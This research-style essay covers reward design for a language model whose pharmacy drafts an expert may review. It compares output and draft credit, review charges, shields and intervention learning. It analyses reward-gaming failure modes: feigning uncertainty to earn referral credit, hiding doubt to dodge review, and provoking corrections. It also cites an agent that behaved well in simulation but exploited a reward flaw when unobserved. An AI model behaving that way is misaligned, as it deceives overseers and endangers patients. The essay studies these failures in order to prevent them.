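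All this assumes that the model responds to fairly small differences in expected reward, but prompted models often respond to them poorly. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, when a deduction was moved from consultation to independent answers, the rate at which six models asked for help changed less than the expected scores implied. Replacing a penalty for waiting with an equal fixed penalty also changed their behaviour. Training may make a model more sensitive to its rewards than prompting does, but setting b close to either limit would be unwise.

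### What a referred draft still earns

With the bonus in place, each unit of accuracy in a referred draft is worth 1 − b. At b = 0.75, raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.15 to the reward, which is more than the effort cost of 0.1. Careful work would therefore still raise the model's net reward even if the pharmacy reviewed every draft. This holds for bonuses up to about 0.83. Between 0.83 and 0.87, careful work raises the net reward only on drafts that the system releases.

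A review charge of 0.15 under full output credit would also bring the reward for referral to 0.80, which is in the right range. But with the independent expert, the accuracy of a referred draft would still not affect the reward. Draft credit with a bonus of b gives exactly the same reward as output credit would if the reviewer corrected a share b of wrong drafts and never spoiled a right one. With draft credit, though, developers choose b themselves, so the incentive to draft well doesn't shrink as the expert gets better.

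The draft can keep its full value if developers split the reward, as CoFiRE does for first answers. They would reward the answer's text based only on the expert's verdict and the effort penalty, and apply the bonus and the charge only to the confidence report. A careless draft could then no longer gain from the bonus, and b would only have to set the right referral threshold. The separation would be imperfect because the answer and the report still share parameters.

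In *TCPO*, Liao, Chen and Tang (2026) offer some evidence for crediting attempts individually. They trained a model that revises its answers after feedback from an automatic checker. Rewarding each attempt for its own score, rather than the whole sequence for its outcome, raised the share of mathematics problems solved within eight tries from 56.6% to 59.0%. Successful runs also needed slightly fewer attempts, averaging 1.71 instead of 1.84. The solve rate counts success at any attempt, so it doesn't isolate the quality of first drafts.

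### Discounting success that came from a hint

Sometimes a model gets help before it has finished an answer, so there is no uncorrected draft to judge. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with GRPO, the best-known group-relative training algorithm. On very hard problems every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing, but hints can produce some successes. When the hint was the opening of a correct solution, the success rate on hard mathematics problems rose with the hint's length, from 9.1% with no hint to 79.0% with the full solution. But a model that trains on these successes may learn to follow hints that it won't have later.

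Their method multiplies the credit for each response by the probability of that response without the hint, divided by its probability with the hint. If the chance of success is p without the hint and q with it, then on average successes keep p/q of their credit, and penalties for failures grow by a factor of (1 − p)/(1 − q). For a problem with success rates of 9.1% and 79.0%, those factors are about 0.12 and 4.3.

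The discount varies by response. In one of their examples, the model has to prove an inequality. If the hint only suggests a starting point and the model works out the rest, the response would have been nearly as likely without the hint, so it keeps nearly all its credit. If the model copies the whole argument from the hint, the response loses most of its credit.

On average, the discount gives the same result as draft credit without a bonus. Success with help has probability q and keeps p/q of its value, so the expected credit is p. Under the discount a response can keep part of its credit, whereas draft credit is always 1 or 0. The method improved average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 3.9 points over ordinary GRPO. In smaller models, earlier methods that trained on hinted attempts without a discount did worse than training without hints.

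A pharmacist who told the model to check the kidney dosing table and let it finish the answer would be giving this kind of hint. The method doesn't apply to a correction she writes herself, because it compares the probabilities one model assigns to its own response with and without help. Agrawal and colleagues also recommend the shortest hint that works, since longer hints make the weights more variable.

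### When the expert misjudges the draft

Draft credit depends heavily on the expert's verdict, and a pharmacist who reads a plausible draft before thinking through the case may accept its mistake. Suppose experts pass a share m of wrong drafts and reject a share w of right ones. The value of a unit of accuracy in a referred draft then falls from 1 − b to

(1 − m − w)(1 − b).

For the reviewer who fixes 80% of wrong drafts and spoils 2% of right ones, m is 0.20 and w is 0.02 if the verdicts match the corrections. Without a bonus, draft accuracy is worth 0.78 under draft credit and 0.18 under output credit. The order would reverse for a reviewer who missed most errors. Output credit would reward good drafts almost fully, because the reviewer would correct few drafts, and draft credit would be based on little reliable information.

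Missed errors also make feigning more attractive, because a wrong draft that the expert passes earns 1 instead of b. At b = 0.75, an expert who missed half of all errors would raise the reward for a careless referral to about 0.86, the same as for a careful release. The pharmacy could avoid anchoring by having the pharmacist answer the question before she sees the draft. This takes more time and loses any help the draft might give her, but doing it on a random sample would at least show how often experts miss errors.

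Many drafts are partly right. For instance, the model might name the correct dose but the wrong interval between doses, and marking the draft right or wrong would discard that information. Developers could instead give the draft a score v between 0 and 1, but they would have to scale the bonus b to match, so that the total reward is v + b(1 − v). If they added the full bonus of 0.75 for any mistake, a half-right draft would receive 1.25, more than a perfect one.

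A wrong draft can also lead the expert to the right answer, but draft credit does not reward this. Liao and colleagues face a similar problem with early attempts that fail but help later ones. They compare the best result after a failed attempt with the best results after other failed attempts at the same stage of the same problem. Adding this comparison raised their solve rate from 62.2% to 63.4%. They caution that it can credit an attempt for corrections that came later. That risk would be larger with a human expert, who might have found the answer whatever the draft contained.

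When a question has several acceptable answers, a system that infers the verdict from the edits can count a safe draft as an error. The easiest way to implement draft credit has this problem, because it compares the stored draft with the final text and treats any substantial change as an error. Pharmacists may rewrite safe advice because they prefer another wording or an equally good schedule. If they did this to 30% of acceptable drafts, w would be at least 0.30, and the model would receive bonuses for errors it had not made. The pharmacist should instead record, before editing, whether the draft would have been safe to send to the nurse as it stood.

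## Which action is reinforced when a supervisor replaces it

Draft credit determines how much reward the model gets for a corrected answer. The training program must also specify which text that reward reinforces, the model's draft or the pharmacist's replacement.

Researchers who train robots and other control systems faced this choice years before those who train language models. In their systems, a supervisor, either a person or a program, overrides a dangerous action just before the machine carries it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that formally guarantee safety and distinguishes four ways to record an overridden action for training.

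### Four records of the same correction

In the dosing question, the model wrote "halve the dose" and reported a confidence of 40, and the pharmacist changed the answer to the full dose. The model learns something different about this case from each record.

| What the program records | Reward it attaches | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| The draft | The final answer's reward | To rely on the correction |
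| The draft | The same reward minus a penalty | To avoid needing a correction |
| The replacement | The final answer's reward | To imitate the pharmacist |
| Both texts | The penalised reward for the draft, the full reward for the replacement | To avoid the draft and imitate the pharmacist |

Full output credit means recording the draft with the reward for the final answer. The nurse received a correct answer, so the update can make both "halve the dose" and the report of 40 more probable.

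With a penalty for each draft the pharmacist changes, a right draft still earns 1 and a wrong one earns less. If she finds and fixes every mistake, a penalty of 0.25 produces the same rewards as draft credit with a bonus of 0.75 for flagged errors, and a penalty of 1 produces the same rewards as draft credit alone. A review charge, by contrast, applies even when the pharmacist finds nothing to change. The model can avoid the penalty for changes by writing a better draft, but it can also avoid it by reporting 85, because the pharmacist then never sees the draft.

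If the program records the replacement, the update raises the probability of the pharmacist's text and neither rewards nor penalizes the draft. It is then unclear where the confidence report belongs, because it described the draft. Attaching it to the pharmacist's answer would reward the model for giving a right answer with low confidence.

Suppose the model answers the question eight times, always with low confidence, and two of the drafts are right. The pharmacist's answer replaces the other six. If the program records the drafts with the final reward, all eight earn 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. With a penalty of any size for replaced drafts, the right drafts have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, the same as if nobody had corrected them. But if all eight drafts are wrong, they all receive the same penalty, so every advantage is zero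 again, and the model can learn what it should have written only from the pharmacist's answer.

### A comparison on a simulated quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues tested the four records on a simulated quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) that had to hold its position despite disturbances. A safety program replaced each unsafe action either with a random safe action or with the safe action closest to the one proposed. The researchers averaged the results over ten runs of each of five learning algorithms.

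Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides under both kinds of replacement. It also beat the average for agents trained without a safety program. Recording the safe action, alone or together with the penalised one, helped when the program chose the closest safe action but lowered performance when replacements were random.

A random safe action is seldom worth imitating, which probably explains part of that result. Krasowski and colleagues also point out that some learning algorithms assume the recorded action came from the current policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), which isn't true of a replacement. Group-relative updates make the same assumption, so a developer who adds the pharmacist's answer to the group as a ninth attempt has to adjust for it.

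The experiment supports a penalty over plain output credit, at least where the agent can't hide its action from the supervisor. It provides less evidence about imitating a pharmacist, because a pharmacist's answers are much better than random safe ones.

### What happens when the supervisor leaves

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) already treated dependence on a supervisor as a concern. It proposed a shield, a program that uses a safety rule to determine which actions an agent may take. One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds and can let in two litres a second, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

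Alshiekh and colleagues considered two rewards for an unsafe action that the shield replaces with a safe one. The first is a punishment, which teaches the agent that the action is unsafe but doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will never choose it. The second is the reward for the replacement action, which can make unsafe actions part of the best policy because the shield always replaces them. They concluded that with either reward, the shield has to stay active after training.

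In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) measured how their agents performed after the shield was removed. The agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with rewards that encouraged risky attempts to cut off the opponent. The shield blocked moves that were too likely to end in a collision and let the agent choose among the rest. In two of the training conditions, the agent also lost 100 points for each blocked move, the same penalty as for losing a game. The table shows wins in 1,000 games after training.

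| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Penalty, strict threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Penalty, lenient threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield in place, all four agents did about equally well. When it was removed, the agent that trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one that trained with a shield and no penalty. Adding penalties recovered less than half of that difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were too remote from the danger because they applied to moves that might lead to a collision later, while the unshielded agent lost points for actual collisions.

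The experiment shows why a pharmacy should test drafts without the expert, since the supervised results alone would have shown almost no difference between these agents. The comparison is inexact because a shield removes bad moves from the agent's choices, while an expert corrects a finished answer.

Later work on safety filters, which also replace unsafe actions, reaches different but compatible conclusions about how serious the problem is. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not limit what an agent can eventually achieve with the filter still in place.

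Recent methods let the policy depend on the filter and keep the filter in deployment. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a filter, adds no safety penalty to the task reward, and deploys the two together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps its training filter for deployment, and finds that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides.

A robot can learn to avoid overrides, even without a penalty for them, when they interfere with its task and lower its reward. Under output credit, a pharmacist's correction usually raises the model's reward, so training gives the model no comparable incentive to avoid correction.

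### Algorithms that ignore an override

Some learning algorithms don't adapt to overrides. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, with a rule that determines which action takes effect for a given policy. In this setting, called a modified-action Markov decision process, algorithms that reach the same policy without interference can reach different ones.

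Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action that takes effect, learns the policy that would be best if nobody overrode its actions. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward account for overrides. One version of Sarsa, an algorithm related to Q-learning, accounts for future overrides but ignores a possible override of its current action.

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent could do a task in simulation or for real. Either way, it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before each real run, the supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the run if the agent exploited the flaw in that simulation. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor caught it every time. An evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies that earn more reward, learned to do the task properly in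 simulation and exploit the flaw for real. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour is preferable despite its lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious.

The effect also depends on which action the algorithm records. If it records the action as it was before the override, the override becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to account for it. This is usually the case for a language model under output credit. The algorithm records the draft and the confidence report, while the pharmacist's work appears only in the reward. Developers should therefore expect training to adapt the model to the corrections, including by teaching it to provoke them if that increases its reward.

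### When a takeover counts as a mistake

These older results come from small problems. In more recent robot learning work, people take over a physical machine during training. The established approach, DAgger, collects the expert's actions in situations the learner reaches and trains the learner to imitate them. In the versions closest to expert review, the person takes control only when the robot starts to go wrong.

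Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, instead used the timing of the takeover, reasoning that people often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it. Their method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a person intervenes and 0 to every other step, with no separate reward for the task. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the car should learn to avoid the situation rather than imitate the braking. Across simulated tasks, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best version of DAgger, with a larger advantage when the experts were poor.

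The method works only if interventions are a good sign of bad behaviour, and a robot can sometimes avoid interventions without doing its job. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a simulated supervisor intervened in a lunar landing task based on the lander's vertical speed. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. RIFT, which adjusts an existing policy, also avoided interventions but learned to land, sometimes circling back for a second attempt.

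The lander's staying off the ground resembles the pharmacy model's hiding its uncertainty, though hiding uncertainty is easier because the model only has to report 85.

More recent methods combine a penalty with other signals. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to make small adjustments to a fixed policy it had learned from 20 demonstrations. A success earned 10 points. A takeover subtracted 0.05 points from the step before it and less from the two steps before that. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt counted, so the total penalty could not exceed about 0.2 points. The program also used each human correction as a label.

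They removed one component at a time on the easiest task, putting a peg into a hole:

| Version | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| No takeover penalty | 92% | 30 minutes, still not settled |
| No training on labels | 20% | 30 minutes, still not settled |

When trained without the penalty, the robot needed help throughout. It barely learned the task without the labels. The penalty was useful even though it was tiny compared with the reward for success, but the robot learned much more from the corrections. This was one easy task, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

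### Reward that flows back to the mistake

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, did nearly the reverse of RLIF by giving a bonus to the steps a person controlled, so that the robot would explore the places people steered it towards. But reinforcement learning usually passes credit backwards, so an action earns some of the value of what follows it. A bonus on the takeover can therefore also reinforce the mistake that caused it.

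They prevented this with two value estimates, called critics. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other includes only the task reward and supplies the value of future steps, so the bonus applies to the takeover but doesn't spread to the steps before it. In simulation, the method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, success fell as the bonus rose.

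Output credit has the same fault as the single critic, because the reward for the correction also reinforces the low-confidence report that led to it. A group-relative algorithm that gives every part of the output the same advantage doesn't distinguish the answer from the report at all. Crediting them separately in a language model has roughly the same effect as adding the second critic for the robot.

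In tests with four human participants on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL beat every alternative. RLIF failed to learn within the allotted steps, as did a method that stored the person's actions with the rewards that followed them (the third record in the table above). On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts. The same method without the bonus never succeeded, although both versions imitated the human corrections.

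Help can also conceal what a robot can do alone. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to choose between the robot's own policy and two automatic helpers. The controller might keep choosing a reliable helper after the policy had improved, so they regularly forced it to leave the robot unassisted for a while. If the robot made enough progress, they made later unassisted periods longer. Over five tasks, the robot succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best alternatives, and people controlled it for only 0.8% of the time. A pharmacy could similarly score drafts on random questions without using the expert's corrections.

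### The pharmacist's answer as a label

In supervised training, the program raises the probability of each word of a given answer. If z is the pharmacist's text and x is the question, it minimises

−log π(z | x),

where π(z | x) is the probability that the model would write z itself. This differs from rewarding the draft because the model doesn't have to find the right answer before training can reinforce it.

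The difference is greatest on very hard questions. If the model has a 5% chance of being right, all eight drafts in a group will be wrong about 66% of the time, and the model then learns nothing about the answer from draft credit. If the chance is 30%, this happens only about 6% of the time. A correction supplies a useful label in both cases, so training on corrections can provide much of the learning signal that draft credit lacks on the hardest referrals.

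Training on labels doesn't restore the incentive to work or to report confidence honestly. Even if it raised the accuracy of an effortless draft from 0.3 to 0.9, the model would still get more reward by referring that draft to the independent expert, given full credit for the final output and no penalty for review.

The quality of the labels also depends on the expert. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) assumes that people always demonstrate the desired action, and reports that poor human actions damage learning. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how well that assumption held when eight participants supervised simulated robots on three tasks. The participants' corrective actions implied a route to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further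 from its goal.

A pharmacist at a desk should make better corrections than someone steering a robot arm in real time. But with the reviewer who fixes 80% of wrong drafts and spoils 2% of right ones, about 15% of the final answers on the hard case would still be wrong, and training would teach the model those answers too. In the study by Xu and colleagues, crowd workers were right less often than the model on the questions where it was least confident, so imitating their answers would probably have made it worse.

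*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) proposes that a robot imitate human corrections where they are reliable and use learned values elsewhere, which would allow it to surpass its supervisor. A pharmacy could similarly train a model only on corrections that a second pharmacist or a reference source confirms.

A correction may also leave out the reasoning that leads to the right answer, which is what the model most needs to learn. The pharmacist writes "give the full dose", perhaps with a sentence of explanation. Training on that text could teach the model to answer this question without improving its answers to others. A short explanation of why the draft was wrong would probably make a better label, although it would take more of her time.

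The program can use the correction as a label and still give draft credit, as long as it scores the confidence report against the draft. If it scored the report against the corrected answer, a report of 40 would count as too low, and training would push the model towards confidence in wrong drafts.

Labels also depend on which drafts the model refers to the pharmacist. If the model understates its uncertainty, the drafts most useful for training go out unreviewed, and the pharmacist corrects only the few that an audit catches.

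## Setting the review charge between the two failures

Under output credit, developers need a review charge high enough to prevent feigning on solvable cases and low enough to prevent hiding on hard ones, and such a charge may not exist.

A referral earns αq − c on average. On the solvable case, this must not exceed the R(0.9) − k that careful work earns, which sets the minimum charge:

c ≥ αq − R(0.9) + k.

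On the hard case, it must be at least the R(0.3) that releasing the draft earns, which sets the maximum:

c ≤ αq − R(0.3).

Both limits depend on how well the system checks released answers, because the release value R includes whatever wrong answers earn by passing a weak check, minus any losses from audits. The table assumes full credit, the independent expert (q = 0.95) and an effort cost of 0.1.

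| Checking of released answers | R(0.9) | R(0.3) | Minimum charge | Maximum charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (s = 0) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| s = 0.6, no audits | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| s = 0.9, no audits | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| s = 0.9, 10% audits, F = 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

When wrong answers pass 60% of the time, a charge of 0.16 is in the middle of the range. Referral then earns 0.79, between the 0.86 from careful work on a solvable case and the 0.72 from releasing a hard one.

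When wrong answers pass 90% of the time, the minimum charge is above the maximum. No charge makes careful work the model's best choice, because a careless draft earns more than a careful one when released. The model earns most by skipping the work and then referring every case if the charge is below 0.02, or releasing every case if it is above 0.02.

Auditing 10% of released answers, with a penalty of 1 for each error found, restores a workable range. This range is only about half as wide as the one at s = 0.6, so the developers would need better estimates of s, q and k to stay inside it.

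### What widens the range

Subtracting the minimum from the maximum gives the width of the range:

R(0.9) − R(0.3) − k.

This is also how much more a careful draft earns than a careless one when both are released. A workable charge therefore exists only if checking released answers already makes careful work worthwhile.

Without audits, the width of the range in this example is 0.6(1 − s) − 0.1, which reaches zero when the false-pass rate s is about 0.83. Cutting s from 0.9 to 0.8 would open a narrow range, from 0.07 to 0.09. If s stayed at 0.9, auditing about 3.5% of released answers would be just enough to open a range, and each further percentage point of audits would widen it by about 0.011.

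Reducing the effort term k also helps. Halving it to 0.05 at s = 0.9 gives a range of workable charges from 0.01 to 0.02, even without audits. Developers choose part of k themselves, since it can come from a penalty on long reasoning. A team that finds no workable charge could try relaxing that penalty before adding more audits.

The width doesn't depend on α or q, because changing either moves both limits by the same amount. If q is the same for every referral, partial credit and a review charge are interchangeable, because only αq − c affects the model's choice. With s = 0.6, a referral is worth 0.76 under either 80% credit with no charge or full credit with a charge of 0.19. At half credit it is worth only 0.475, so the developers would have to add between about 0.25 and 0.39 to the reward for each referral to stop the model from hiding doubt.

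Partial credit and a charge are no longer equivalent when the quality of the reviewed answer depends on the draft. Partial credit then reduces the extra reward for a better draft, while a charge does not, so a charge is the better way to discourage referral.

### What a review really costs

Charges in the range keep the model honest on two kinds of case, but the pharmacy also has to decide which cases an expert should review. Let v be the cost of a review to the pharmacy, on a scale where replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth 1. Review raises the chance of a right answer from p to q, so it is worthwhile when q − p is greater than v. With q = 0.95, the pharmacy's threshold of 0.70 implies that v is 0.25.

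If the checks on released answers are accurate, the developers can set the charge at v, here 0.25. The model then gains by referring a finished draft when 0.95 − 0.25 is greater than p, the same rule the pharmacy uses. This charge is well inside the range for accurate checking.

With a weak check, charging the true cost of 0.25 is a mistake. At s = 0.6, a draft with p = 0.70 has a release value of 0.88, of which 0.18 comes from the chance that it is wrong and passes anyway. To keep the cutoff at 0.70, the developers would have to reduce the charge by 0.18, to 0.07. That is below the minimum of 0.09, so the model would start to report false uncertainty on solvable cases. At a charge of 0.09, the cutoff is 0.65, and the model gains by not reporting its uncertainty about drafts with p between 0.65 and 0.70. At 0.25, the cutoff falls to 0.25, and the model doesn't report its uncertainty about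 the hard case either.

The true cost of a referral also changes during the day. Saketos and colleagues derive this cost for cases that queue for an expert. It is the cost of the review itself plus the expected increase in later costs from adding one more case to the queue. The best policy refers a case when the expected cost of releasing a wrong answer exceeds that sum.

Suppose each waiting case costs 0.01 per period, the expert has a 50% chance of finishing one case in each period, and no more cases arrive. Under their formula for clearing the queue, one more referral then adds a waiting cost of 0.02 if the queue is empty and 0.20 if nine cases are already in it, so a fixed charge can't match both. In their tests, taking the queue into account made no difference when the expert finished each case before the next one arrived.

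They kept the language model fixed and learned only the referral rule, and a pharmacy would probably benefit from keeping the two separate as well. If the review charge rose with the backlog and the prompt revealed the backlog, training could teach the model to report 85 on a busy afternoon for a draft it would rate 40 on a quiet morning. If the pharmacy moved the referral threshold instead of the charge, a report of 40 could mean the same thing all day.

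Which tasks are waiting matters as well as how many. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person and can either search records for missing information or ask that person. In one example, the answer to an urgent task is probably in the records, and the answer to a less urgent task probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer the urgent one first. Adding a third task that only the person can resolve reverses that order, because the agent with the urgent task can probably find the answer in the records, leaving the person free for the third.

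They prove that no priority score calculated from one task alone is always right. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and in simulations its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules. A central controller makes all the decisions, and training does not change the agents that do the work. A charge in the reward for a single draft has the same limitation as a score for a single task, because it can't reflect which other cases need the pharmacist.

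They also warn against judging an agent by how rarely it asks. An agent that has other work to do loses little by asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one of their examples, the chance that the person had to answer under the best policy rose from 50% to 75% when one unit of such work was added.

### One charge for different kinds of case

A pharmacy model is asked many kinds of question, each with its own minimum and maximum charge. A single charge for all of them has to be at least the highest minimum and at most the lowest maximum. The table shows how the limits at s = 0.6 change with the cases and the expert.

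| Cases and expert | Minimum charge | Maximum charge |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Solvable cases take twice the effort | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Hard drafts are right half the time | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Both of these changes | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Expert is right 80% of the time | −0.06 | 0.08 |

Each change to the cases, made alone, still leaves a range of charges that works, but making the changes together leaves none. A charge high enough to make the model work on the more laborious questions would also make it hide its doubt about the drafts that are right half the time.

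Differences in expert accuracy are at least as troublesome, because both limits on the charge move one for one with q. Suppose the pharmacist is right 95% of the time about kidney dosing and 80% of the time about rare drug interactions. A charge of 0.16 works for dosing. For interactions, it reduces the value of a referral to 0.64, which is less than the 0.72 the model earns by releasing a hard draft, even though the pharmacist would have raised the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 80%.

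This problem arises when the model can distinguish the two kinds of question, which is easy if they differ by topic. If the pharmacist is less accurate in the afternoon and the model can't infer the time from the prompt, it can respond only to the average reward for referral. A single charge may then work, although the rewards will be noisier.

The developers could set a separate charge for each topic, using a second expert to estimate the first one's accuracy. Better checks and more audits would also help by widening the range for every topic. Draft credit with a bonus for flagged errors avoids this difficulty as long as the expert judges drafts reliably, because the reward doesn't depend on the corrected answer's accuracy.

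The last row of the table includes negative charges, which are bonuses for referring. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used such a bonus in a program that chose among four antibiotics for urinary tract infections. They trained the prescribing program itself on hospital records, with deferral to the doctor as a fifth option. Deferring earned the reward for what the doctor had prescribed, plus a bonus between 0 and 0.10.

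A bonus made sense because the doctor would see the patient anyway. An unnecessary recommendation from the program took up the doctor's attention, so the researchers wanted it to make one only where doctors were likely to go wrong. Laboratory tests had also shown which of the four drugs would work for each patient, so no wrong prescription could be scored as correct, and concealing uncertainty would not have increased the program's reward.

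When the deferral rate rose from 45% to 85%, the program reduced ineffective prescriptions by more on the cases it kept, by 3.1 percentage points relative to doctors instead of 2.0. But it kept far fewer cases, so the reduction across all patients fell from about 1.1 percentage points to about 0.5.

### A budget instead of a price

A developer who can't estimate the right charge might limit the number of referrals instead. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, analyse a system that may consult an expert on at most a fixed share of cases. It has one predictor that works alone and another that also uses the expert's input. For any given pair of predictors, the best rule is to consult the expert when the expected reduction in error exceeds a threshold set by the limit. With a 20% limit, the threshold is the value that only the top 20% of expected reductions exceed.

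That threshold works like a charge that adjusts to the number of hard cases. Suppose a pharmacy can review 200 of every 1,000 questions, and 200 of them are hard, so the budget covers exactly the cases that need review. If the number of hard cases doubles, 200 of them get no review. If it halves, the system can use the other 100 reviews on solvable cases, where each review raises the chance of a right answer by only about 0.05. With a fixed charge, the standard for referral would stay the same and the expert's workload would vary.

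Under output credit, though, a budget needs a charge alongside it, because the budget limits how many drafts reach the expert without changing what each referral earns. At s = 0.6, a referral with full credit and no charge earns 0.95, more than the model can get from releasing any draft in the example. If the system refers the drafts with the lowest reported confidence, the model gains by reporting low confidence on every draft. The reports would stop showing which drafts need help, and the expert would review more or less random cases.

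Pugnana and colleagues train both predictors and the rule for choosing between them. In the version that trains all three together, the loss counts the first predictor's errors only on cases where the system doesn't consult the expert. Training can therefore leave that predictor inaccurate on the other cases, as it can with a classifier that learns to defer.

### Charging a controller instead of the model

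Sowietzki and colleagues avoid this neglect with ARIA, a small controller that decides when a cheap language model, the executor, should get advice from a stronger one. The controller's only inputs are roughly how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the executor has already had advice. These inputs have 24 possible combinations, and the controller learns whether consulting is worth the charge in each. A solved task earns a reward of 1, and the charge for each consultation was between 0.019 and 0.029 in the main experiments. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost of running the test.

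| Test | Executor alone | With ARIA | Advisor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 18.0%, $11.48 | 48.0%, $22.09 | 62.0%, $45.90 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 21.3%, $9.76 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 51.3%, $60.99 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 72.5%, $5.07 | 93.3%, $7.77 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

The timing of consultations mattered as well as their number. On software repair, ARIA consulted the advisor 2.78 times per task. A version that consulted it at random, 2.53 times per task, solved only 28.0% of tasks.

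Sowietzki and colleagues also tested higher prices on software repair.

| Price per consultation | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| 0.10 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| 0.15 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |

Raising the charge from 0.03 to 0.10 removed 0.75 consultations per task and lowered the success rate by 14 points. Each consultation removed therefore lost about 0.19 of a solved task, nearly twice the new charge, so a well-trained controller should have kept most of them. It probably didn't partly because the researchers never retrained it at the higher charges. They recalculated its choices from tasks it had attempted at the lowest charge. The test also had only 50 tasks, which they ran three times. The steep drop is therefore weak evidence about what a charge of 0.10 would do in a full training run.

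Training leaves the executor unchanged, so ARIA can't weaken the executor's drafts, but the executor also doesn't learn to use the advice. In 58% of the software tasks that still failed with ARIA, the main fault was that the executor ignored the advice. This problem doesn't arise when an expert corrects the answer directly.

### Charging a model that writes its own answers

In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a model both to answer and to decide when to defer to an expert, with a fixed charge for deferring. In their main set-up, three copies of the model work on a problem for three rounds. In each round, a copy can endorse an existing answer, write a new one, or defer to an expert and adopt the expert's answer. The reward for deferring is the correctness of the expert's answer minus the charge, which is full output credit with a review charge. They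 tried charges from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose among them by performance on held-out problems. Stronger language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, stood in for the human expert.

Training compares the rewards for every available option in each situation in the training data. Suppose the charge is 0.3 for deferring and 0.1 for writing a new answer. If only the expert would be right, the rewards for endorsing, writing and deferring are 0, −0.1 and 0.7, so training favours deferring. If every option would lead to a right answer, the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.7, so training discourages deferring. Any charge for deferring between 0.1 and 1 gives the same ranking in both situations. The exact size matters when the model can't distinguish the two situations and has to respond to an average of them.

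Besides being trained with the charge, the model learns to reproduce the expert's answers on about 2,000 examples. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of decisions in which the model defers, and the number after it is the system's accuracy in percent.

| Training | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 / 88.2 | 24 / 33.3 | 19 / 68.3 |
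| Rewards with a charge | 26 / 88.4 | 20 / 32.5 | 15 / 70.5 |
| Rewards and expert answers | 17 / 89.9 | 12 / 35.8 | 5 / 73.6 |

Training with the charge reduced deferral by three or four percentage points. Adding the expert's answers reduced it by another eight to ten, while accuracy rose on all three tests. A pharmacy would want this kind of reduction, because it seems to come largely from a more capable model.

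Without the expert or other copies, the model's accuracy also rose, from 72.8% to 82.1% on school mathematics and from 58.0% to 61.6% on general knowledge. Output credit evidently didn't ruin the model's own answers here. But the reward adjusted the choice among the three options rather than the text of the answer, and the expert's answers gave the model a separate reason to improve. The result is therefore encouraging for the combination but provides little evidence about what a charge would do alone.

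SWE-Protégé (Kon and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model that does the work. Sowietzki and colleagues describe the method as teaching a small software-engineering model to recognise when it needs expert help and to act on the guidance it gets. This training could make the model less likely to ignore advice, but it could also weaken the model's own work, which can't happen to ARIA's executor.

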